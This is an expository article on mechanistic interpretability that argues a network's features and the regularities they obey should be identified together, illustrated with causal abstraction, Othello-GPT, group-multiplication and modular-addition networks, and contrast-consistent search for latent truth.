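# Discovering a Neural Network's Features Together with the Regularities They Obey

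## Features, regularities and three orders of discovery

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look inside a network for quantities that take part in the computation. They then describe how those quantities depend on the input and on each other, and how what the network does next depends on them. The quantities are features, and the dependencies are regularities. With most methods, researchers settle on one before looking for the other. Joint identification means searching for both at once.

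*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for such explanations. Someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another practical goal such as finer control. A bare list of features does not meet that standard, because nobody can predict from it what the network will do. A tidy algorithm that nobody has tied to anything inside the network does not meet it either.

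### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input. If a layer has *d* neurons, its activations on one input are a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the activation space.

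Most recent work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each transformer layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as the encoding of the input plus everything the components have added so far:

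$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Because the state is a sum, researchers can ask how much of it came from which component.

Early work treated the neuron as the natural unit of analysis. Barez and colleagues describe an easy case, which would be a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Sharkey and colleagues report problems with larger units too: attention heads (the parallel units within an attention module) are also polysemantic, whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may stretch across several layers.

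One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes many more features than it has neurons. A *d*-dimensional space has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. For example, a layer of two neurons can encode three features in directions 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then responds to at least two of the features. Reading off one feature also picks up −0.5 times the value of any other active feature, so the arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together.

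The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space, the projection of the activations onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to the activations shifts behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, all activations are approximately weighted sums of such directions, while in the weak version this holds only for some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and counterexamples to the strong one, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat linearity as a useful approximation. They are equally careful about superposition, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. The fact that single neurons are often poor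 units therefore doesn't show that directions are always good ones.

### What the word "feature" covers

Researchers use the word "feature" for different objects. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses in mechanistic interpretability: an individual neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the word is also ambiguous between something inside the network and a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. "The network has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" is a claim about both, and the evidence for one may be much better than the evidence for the other.

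A feature is a quantity computed from a network's activations that someone proposes as a unit of the network's computation. This definition is broad enough for all four uses of the term. It concerns the quantity itself rather than what the quantity represents, which may or may not have a name in any human language. A candidate feature is any member of the set that a method searches over, whether or not the network uses it.

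The dictionary entries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small separate model that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction and adds up the results:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i$$

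Training rewards accurate reconstruction of *h* from few active coefficients. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the outcome as an approximate decomposition in which the decoder weights are the feature directions and the coefficients are the feature activations. The entries are often easier to interpret than neurons. But Joshi and colleagues claim only that training finds a sparse basis that reconstructs the training data well, not that these are the only features one could have found or that the network computes with them.

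### Four kinds of regularity

A regularity is a statement of how features depend on inputs, on one another or on outputs. It can concern normal runs or interventions. In an intervention, a researcher sets part of the network's internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run.

Some regularities link inputs to features. One example is "this neuron is active when the current word is 'blue'", which anyone can check by feeding in text and recording the neuron's activations.

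Other regularities describe how one feature changes when someone intervenes on another. Bubble sort, for example, repeatedly compares neighbours in a list and swaps them if they are out of order. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) writes it as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each from the others. One variable records whether the left number is larger than the right one, and a later variable holds the number that ends up in the left place. For the list 5, 3, the comparison is true, so 3 moves to the left. If someone forces the comparison to false, 5 stays there. If a network sorted lists this way, the corresponding regularity would describe how its "left place" feature changes when someone overwrites its "comparison" feature.

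A third sort is a consistency relation, a constraint that several features satisfy together. Geiger and colleagues give a small model that computes the larger of two positive numbers from three intermediate quantities: the amount by which the first exceeds the second (or zero), the amount by which the second exceeds the first (or zero), and the sum of the two numbers. The output is half the sum of these three quantities. For inputs 5 and 3, the quantities are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. In every normal run, at least one of the two differences is zero. An intervention that sets the second difference to 2 as well breaks this relation, and the output becomes 6, which is neither of the inputs. A relation can therefore hold without exception in ordinary data and still fail under intervention, so a regularity needs to be stated with the conditions under which it holds.

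Finally, some regularities link features to behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a direction in a language model's residual stream that steers the model towards or away from refusing a request. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on how they found the link. On Joshi and colleagues' account, activations that predict refusal show that refusal is decodable at that layer, while a change in the refusal rate after overwriting them shows that the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this direction is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new attacks on the model's safeguards.

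A circuit combines several regularities. It is a subset of a network's parts, with the links between them, that researchers claim produces a behaviour. In a well-known early example, the parts were attention heads that together identify the indirect object of a clause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces the move from such circuits to ones whose nodes are SAE features. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling parts of the network or replacing their values, then observing the effect on the behaviour.

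### Interventions on a network that adds

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a network with three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, that adds three numbers without making mistakes. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two inputs to get an intermediate sum S1, keeps the third input in a separate state *w*, and then adds S1 and *w*.

The test uses two inputs. On [1, 3, 5] the algorithm computes S1 = 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6] it computes S1 = 9 and outputs 15. If we run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] again but replace S1 with the 9 from the other run, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. If the network holds S1 in L3, then it should also output 14 when we run it on [1, 3, 5] and overwrite L3 with the value L3 takes on [4, 5, 6]. Replacing part of the state with the value it takes on a different input is called an interchange intervention.

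The swap can distinguish networks that no ordinary test would tell apart. A second network might add the last two numbers first and hold that sum in L3. It would also get every addition right. But its L3 value on [4, 5, 6] would be 11, and moving that value into the run on [1, 3, 5] would give 1 + 11 = 12, whereas the original hypothesis predicts 14.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's prediction. If both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. If the inputs differ, the two measures can differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents a small network for a logical task on two true-or-false values, along with a proposed algorithm that has two intermediate variables. The network is correct on all four possible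 inputs. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable, so there are 32 swaps in all. Six of them give the wrong output, so IIA is 81.25%.

Causal abstraction is the relation that these swaps test for. A simpler causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on it. The definition that Geiger and colleagues use needs two translations. The alignment map τ turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm, and a subscript for an intervention. The condition is then

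$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ in the domain of } \omega$$

The left side means intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state. The right side means translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm. Both must give the same result. In the adding network, overwriting L3 and translating the resulting state gives S1 = 9, *w* = 5 and a final sum of 14. Setting S1 to 9 in the algorithm and running it on [1, 3, 5] gives the same three values. IIA is a weaker check because it compares only the outputs and reports the proportion that match.

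Geiger and colleagues also check the condition exhaustively, on a network whose weights they set by hand to satisfy it. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the task is to decide whether the first pair and the second pair are both matched or both mismatched. The algorithm has one variable for each pair. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations for a swap from one source input and 531,441 for swaps from two, and the condition holds for all of them. For a trained network, they note, inspecting the weights gives no clue whether it uses this algorithm, and somebody has to find the translation.

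### Three orders of discovery

Researchers who start with features decompose the network into components, describe what each one does, and then validate the descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues call this sequence reverse engineering. With current tools, it often means training an SAE, labelling its entries, and tracing a circuit among them.

Other researchers start with the regularities. They write down an algorithm, or at least a set of concepts, and search the network for something that plays each role. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the proposed algorithm to supervise the learning of groups of linear features that match its variables. It relies on distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which learns a rotation of activation space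 under which interchange interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. The weakness of this order is that somebody has to think of the algorithm first. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) by a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who had started from the way people carry digits would have looked for the wrong variables.

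The remaining option is to search for the features and the regularities together. Researchers already do this informally. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, recommend that when validation fails, researchers revise either the decomposition or the hypotheses about its parts. Formal versions exist in causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causal variables from data. Joshi and colleagues note that its methods typically need observations under several interventions to learn both the variables and the causal structure among them.

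With *F* for the features and *R* for the regularities, the joint search has the general form

$$\min_{F,\,R}\; \mathrm{misfit}(F,R) + \lambda_F\,\mathrm{cost}(F) + \lambda_R\,\mathrm{cost}(R)$$

The misfit measures how far the network departs from what the regularities predict for those features. One minus IIA could be used. More generally, Geiger and colleagues build a graded measure by choosing a distance between predicted and actual states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. Their example compares ordinary addition with a coarse model that adds only multiples of ten. The average gap is 4.5, because rounding the numbers down before adding them loses a carry for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and each lost carry lowers the result by ten.

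The cost terms keep the explanation small. For features, they might count dictionary entries or penalise a complicated alignment map; for regularities, they might count links or the length of the rules. Without them, a table of all 1,000 answers would explain the addition of three single digits as well as the rule "add the first two, then add the third", at least in normal runs. The researcher chooses the distribution over interventions and the weights λ, which set how much misfit to accept for a simpler explanation. Even with these choices fixed, several explanations may fit one network equally well. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition, and would judge decompositions by how well they support explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

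The two sequential orders are restricted versions of the same problem. A features-first method chooses *F* by another criterion that does not involve *R*, such as sparse reconstruction. It then fixes *F*, so the objective's term for *F* is constant, and minimises over *R* alone. A regularities-first method fixes *R*, making the term for *R* constant, and minimises over *F*.

The adding network shows how the searches differ in size. Suppose each variable is stored in a single hidden neuron, and the network might add any two of the inputs first. If the pair of neurons is fixed, there are six possibilities to test, because each of the three algorithms allows two ways of assigning the variables to the neurons. If the algorithm is fixed instead, there are also six, because two variables can be placed in three neurons in six ways. The joint search, which fixes neither, has eighteen. In a large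 network the variables may occupy any set of neurons or parts of their activations, and the Stanford AI Lab post calls the number of alignments to test "astronomically large" even when the algorithm is given.

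## Why the choice of features and the choice of regularities depend on each other

Searching for features and regularities together requires covering more possibilities than finding either one first and then the other. The justification for this extra work starts from what makes something a feature.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles. Researchers cannot see either directly, but posit them because they help to explain something visible, which for features is the network's behaviour. They hold that the ideal explanation of a network consists of computations over learned representations. A direction in activation space that affects no later layer would not be part of that explanation, however closely it matched a human concept. So a quantity counts as a feature partly because of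 its role in the computation.

Describing a quantity's role in a network requires stating regularities, such as which inputs make the quantity large and what then changes later in the network. Regularities are in turn stated in terms of features. To write "the output is the product of *a* and *b*", we must first treat *a* and *b* as quantities worth naming. Choosing the features therefore limits which regularities we can state simply, and choosing the regularities limits which quantities can serve as features.

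Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give an example from physics. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance. But the force in Newton's law depends on the squared distance, so one could equally call it a linear representation of that quantity. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. The example also supports the more definite conclusion that it depends on which law the feature enters. If the network also predicted travel times at constant speed, plain distance would be more convenient for that calculation.

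Finding the features first, or the regularities first, may still work. With the right features, the regularities may be easy to find. But an error in either one makes the other look more complex, and researchers can easily mistake that complexity for a property of the network.

### Whether activation statistics can settle the features

One objection is that features leave traces in the statistics of the activations, so a good enough method could recover them without any hypothesis about what the network does with them. Researchers train SAEs in the hope that this is true, and some mathematical results support it. When a layer linearly mixes independent, non-Gaussian quantities, and there are no more of them than neurons, independent component analysis can recover them up to order, sign and scale.

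However, "independent" and "rarely active together" both describe how features depend on one another. A method that assumes either has therefore fixed some of the regularities in advance.

The activations at one layer also don't show how later layers use them. For example, a layer of two neurons might store two yes-or-no facts about an image, whether the object is red and whether it is square, as the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), all equally common. A dictionary with one entry per fact needs one active entry on average. Adding a third entry for "red and square" lowers the average to 0.75, because (1,1) then needs one entry instead of two. The larger dictionary therefore scores better on a sparsity criterion.

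Suppose two networks share this layer. In the first network, the next layer uses the two facts separately, while in the second it responds only to their combination. Any method that uses only the shared activations gives both networks the same dictionary. This dictionary is misleading for the first network, because its "red" entry is zero on red squares even though the next layer treats them as red. In practice, the statistics don't determine a single dictionary anyway, since SAEs trained on the same activations differ from run to run.

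### One product in two vocabularies

Suppose a network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and stores them in two neurons as

$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Its output *y* has two equally correct descriptions:

$$y = ab = \frac{h_1^2 - h_2^2}{2}$$

For *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the product is 3. The neurons hold 4/√2 and 2/√2. Their squares are 8 and 2, and half the difference between these squares is also 3.

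Interventions don't distinguish between the two descriptions either. If a researcher overwrites *h*₁ with 6/√2 and leaves *h*₂ alone, the second formula predicts (18 − 2)/2 = 8. In the other vocabulary, the same overwrite raises *a* to 4 and *b* to 2, and their product is 8. Every intervention has an exact translation because *a* and *b* determine *h*₁ and *h*₂, and vice versa. The only difference is that changing one quantity in one vocabulary changes two in the other.

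The network's own nonlinearity could favour one of them. If the next neurons square their inputs, one can take *h*₁ and another *h*₂, and the formula with squares follows the computation neuron by neuron. If the network contains a unit that multiplies two signals, it can recover *a* and *b* and multiply them. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a network of the squaring kind. Its neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, so they can't multiply directly. The construction gets the product of two quantities *C* and *S* from

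$$CS = 4\left[\left(\frac{C+S}{4}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{C-S}{4}\right)^2\right]$$

and approximates each square with eight ReLUs, to within 1/49. Anyone who searched this network for a neuron that multiplies *C* by *S* would not find one.

The input statistics are a less reliable guide. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both are always nonzero, but on every input exactly one of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is zero, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ are sparser but not independent. A researcher would therefore pick *a* and *b* when looking for independent features, but *h*₁ and *h*₂ when looking for sparse ones. If *a* and *b* are instead independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and equal variance, then *h*₁ and *h*₂ are too, and the statistics give no reason to prefer either pair.

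A second output can break the tie. If the network also outputs *z* = *a*, this takes one term in the first vocabulary and two in the second, where *z* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2. If the second output is instead *a* + *b*, it takes two terms in the first vocabulary and one in the second, where it equals √2 *h*₁. Each further regularity narrows the choice of features, which is the main reason for choosing features and regularities together. The number of terms also depends on the operations allowed. If a description may use only sums and squares, the product takes two squares in either vocabulary. A joint search therefore requires a definition of a simple regularity in advance, just as it requires a limit on the alignment map.

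### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

Researchers have run into the same problem in trained networks. In the next three cases, they revised features and regularities by hand over several years. These cases are evidence that the two choices interact, but they are not evidence that any particular method for making the choices together works, because nobody ran a formal joint search.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to continue transcripts of Othello games with legal moves. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network receives only a list of squares, with no indication that there is a board. After it was trained on 20 million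 games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

To test whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict some property from activations. The probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer did well. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board had no simple linear form.

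Nanda and colleagues then relabeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes became almost perfect.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear, Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

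*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) replicated the result with almost the same accuracies.

Arithmetic explains the change. Let *r* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then *r* times *t*. A linear probe can add *r* and *t* with any weights but can't multiply them. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found was therefore in the conversion from the network's features, "mine" and "yours", to the ones they probed for, black and white.

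The rules of the game also become simpler in terms of mine and yours, because one version of the rule for a legal move covers both players, whereas black and white require a version for each. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even turns. Yet the black/white description had passed its own causal tests. When Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe decoded a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against about 2.7 without the adjustment. Nanda and colleagues got about the same control, with 0.10 errors, from the much simpler intervention of adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction.

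Later researchers used the new vocabulary to state rules for individual neurons. Singh, Wen and colleagues (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025) fitted small decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from the mine/yours/empty status of the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. In a test covering the 48 squares outside the centre, they switched off the neurons tied to one pattern on the board. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific but small, and they infer that they are missing other mechanisms.

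The vocabulary has since changed again. The linear probes give 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with one vector per square, **r**ₛ, one per state, **f**꜀, and a matrix **B** computed linearly from the activations. The score for state *c* on square *s* is

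$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{f}_c$$

This probe reaches the same 99% accuracy as the linear probes with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Lee and colleagues could also recover the old directions from its parameters. Interventions based on either description leave almost no errors, so the argument for the new one is that it describes what the squares have in common more compactly.

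Even a good set of features for describing the board may not capture everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. That version accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another, even though both lead to the same board, so the regularity that the board determines the legal moves holds in Othello but not in that network.

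### Group multiplication, explained three times

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five items form the group S₅. Networks trained on group multiplication receive two operations and must output the single operation equivalent to doing one after the other.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the first two explanations conflicted. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks use representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix to each operation so that combining operations becomes multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and described circuits based on cosets. One coset in S₅ is the set of 24 reorderings that move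 item 1 to place 3.

The explanations based on representations and on cosets can involve the same quantities. One representation of a reordering of five items is a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones, where a one in row 3 and column 1 means that item 1 moves to place 3. That entry also records whether the reordering belongs to the coset of reorderings that move item 1 to place 3. Finding this quantity in a network would therefore not decide between the two explanations, which differ on how the network uses it.

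*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offered a combined account and a stricter test. The account uses ρ-sets, which are finite sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. For the test, one builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, calculates the margin by which it scores correct answers above wrong ones, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised scores. If this bound is small enough compared with the margin, the real network must also be right, which guarantees a minimum accuracy.

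The test covered 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of them, because the possible gap was too large for the margin. The unified explanation gave useful guarantees for many, and computing them was faster than checking every input. In many of the networks where it gave no good bound, the researchers could find where the weights departed from the explanation. In some, for instance, a vector that the proof requires to be constant varied. The result shows that the coset description leaves out too much to account for the networks' accuracy, though not that the description is false. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since approached the question by analyzing training in two stages. Patterns built from the group's representations emerge in the first stage and grow in scale in the second.

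### How a network multiplies in modular addition

Modular addition is group multiplication for numbers that wrap around at some *p*. In 2023 Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that a small transformer places each number on a circle, as cos *ka* and sin *ka* for a few frequencies *k*, and scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). To get from the first to the second, it apparently has to multiply:

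$$\cos(k(a+b)) = \cos ka\,\cos kb - \sin ka\,\sin kb$$

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that this account described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how the MLP computes the outputs from the inputs.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) then argued that there were two algorithms. In the Clock, the network multiplies, which the paper says the attention mechanism makes possible. In the Pizza, which the paper found in networks without trainable attention, the network averages the two points on the circle and uses an absolute value instead of multiplying. The average points in the direction *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, so the MLP still has to double the angle. One conjecture was that it did so with the identity from the toy case, by approximating the squares of a sum and a difference and subtracting them.

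Yip and colleagues found something else in the Pizza networks. They described each neuron by its main frequency and by its phase, meaning how far its wave is shifted. In these terms a pattern appeared: the phase of a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice its input phase φ, and the phases lie roughly evenly around the circle. This is what one would expect if the layer approximates the integral

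$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers and used it to bound the MLP's error without running the model on every input. The revision changed both the regularity, from a product to an integral, and the relevant quantities, from sines and cosines to the phases of a family of neurons.

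He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phases in a simpler network with 512 neurons, no attention and *p* = 23. Their theory replaces the ReLU with squaring, which makes the calculation short. For inputs *x* and *y*, a neuron squares the sum of two cosines, and the square contains the product of the cosines along with unwanted terms. With evenly spaced phases, the combined score for answer *j* is proportional to

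$$\sum_k\left[\tfrac12\cos\omega_k(x+y-j)+\tfrac14\cos\omega_k(2x-j)+\tfrac14\cos\omega_k(2y-j)\right],\qquad \omega_k=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

For *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, adding up all eleven frequencies gives 5.25 for the correct answer 8, 2.375 for the false candidates 6 and 10, and −0.5 for everything else. He et al. call the result a "flawed indicator function" because it picks out the right answer but has smaller peaks at twice each input. In the toy case, subtracting a second square removes all the unwanted terms. Here the neurons together cancel only some of them, and no neuron or pair of neurons computes a clean product.

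Researchers now disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues treat them as two versions of one scheme, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the network's approximate version, each neuron is active on a set of candidate answers that includes the right one, and the sets for different frequencies together identify it.

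In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took the original researchers' published Clock and Pizza networks and analysed all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same two-dimensional disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This conclusion rests on a theorem about neurons that add one wave in *a* to one wave in *b*, a form that fits the first layer well but not always the later ones.

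## Fixing the regularities and searching for the features

In the work on Othello-GPT and modular addition, researchers revised both the features and the regularities by hand. They can automate part of this work by writing down relations that a concept must satisfy and using an optimiser to search the activations for a quantity that satisfies them. Joint methods generalise this approach, and many of their difficulties already appear in it.

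### Defining terms by the theory that contains them

New theories often introduce several terms together and explain each through the others, so nobody can define the terms one at a time. In 1970 the philosopher David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey, set out a way to define them all at once. One writes the whole theory as a single sentence and replaces each new term with a variable. A theory *T* with two new terms then amounts to the claim

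$$\exists F_1, F_2 :\; T(F_1, F_2)$$

and the new terms name the pair that makes the formula true. Words that people already understood stay in place and connect the theory to things they can check.

Kaarel Hänni introduced this method, called Ramsification, to interpretability in a LessWrong post written for a team in the winter 2022 round of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program. The post's toy theory has three sentences: electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. The method gives the new terms, "electron" and "charge", whatever meanings make the sentences wrong in the smallest fraction of cases. It has to allow some errors because neural networks rarely satisfy any relation exactly.

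Hänni sees two problems with the method. It doesn't come with a set of meanings to choose from, and some convoluted meaning will probably always fit the theory well. (The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928, that if anything may count as a property, almost any theory is satisfiable.) Hänni proposes addressing both problems by choosing only among the features of a trained network. That gives a definite set to search. The network also learned its representations because they were useful, so many of them should be reasonable abstractions.

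### Relations on tuples of inputs

In Hänni's framework, a concept assigns a value to each input. Truth, for example, assigns each statement a number between 0 and 1. The search runs over candidate features, which Hänni calls "prefeatures". These are simple functions of the activations, such as a projection onto some direction. The search uses candidates because nobody can reliably list the features a network actually uses, and because gradient descent needs a continuous set to move through.

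The researcher then writes down relations that the concept's values must satisfy on small groups of inputs. A statement and its negation form a pair. The statements "P", "if P then Q" and "Q" form a triple. If one writes each relation as an equation *r* = 0, a natural loss for a candidate *f* adds up the squared violations:

$$L(f)=\sum_k\;\sum_{(x_1,\dots,x_m)\in T_k} r_k\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_m)\big)^2$$

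where *T*ₖ is the set of groups to which relation *k* applies.

Ordinary supervised probes also fit this form, since each label is a relation on a single input, *f*(*x*) = *y*. A probe trained on 1,000 labels has 1,000 relations. Hänni treats the number of relations as a measure of how much information the researcher has to supply. If two or three are enough to single out a concept among everything the network represents, the concept must be very natural for the network. Success with thousands of labels is much weaker evidence of naturalness, because the labels specify most of the answer. The approach depends on some important concepts needing only a few relations.

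One of the post's proposed experiments shows how the bet could fail. Suppose a network predicts how a physical system evolves, and we look for quantities that stay constant over time but differ between systems. Energy and momentum qualify, but so does any weighted sum of the two. Requiring the quantities to be uncorrelated doesn't single out energy and momentum, because if two conserved quantities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated too. Hänni asks whether the search would at least find the space that the familiar quantities span. At the time of the post, the team had run none of the new experiments it proposed, but others had already used the approach to look for a truth feature.

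### Contrast-consistent search

Language models sometimes output falsehoods even when their activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to recover that information without labels. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses two of these properties.

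CCS starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). The language model processes both texts, and the researchers record the activations at the last token. CCS then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Without this step, a probe that detected only the last word could output 1 for every *x*⁺ and 0 for every *x*⁻, which would satisfy both properties perfectly.

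The probe *p* is a linear function of the normalised activations, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to minimise, on average over all questions,

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The confidence term penalises a probe that gives both answers a probability near 0.5.

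| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a question, CCS averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). If *p*(*x*⁺) is 0.9 and *p*(*x*⁻) is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes", provided that high values mean "true". The loss can't determine whether they do, because a probe for falsehood would satisfy the same relations. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both interpretations and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe how a further relation, about conjunctions, could in principle determine which interpretation is correct.

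The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of those datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers came out each way) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the prompt began with a list of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The drop may be due to the unusual prompt rather than the false answers, because a list of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model's knowledge survives a misleading context.

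Another of their results casts doubt on the relations themselves. They took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used a standard technique, principal component analysis (PCA), to find the direction along which these differences vary most. PCA doesn't use the consistency relation, yet it reached 70.1%.

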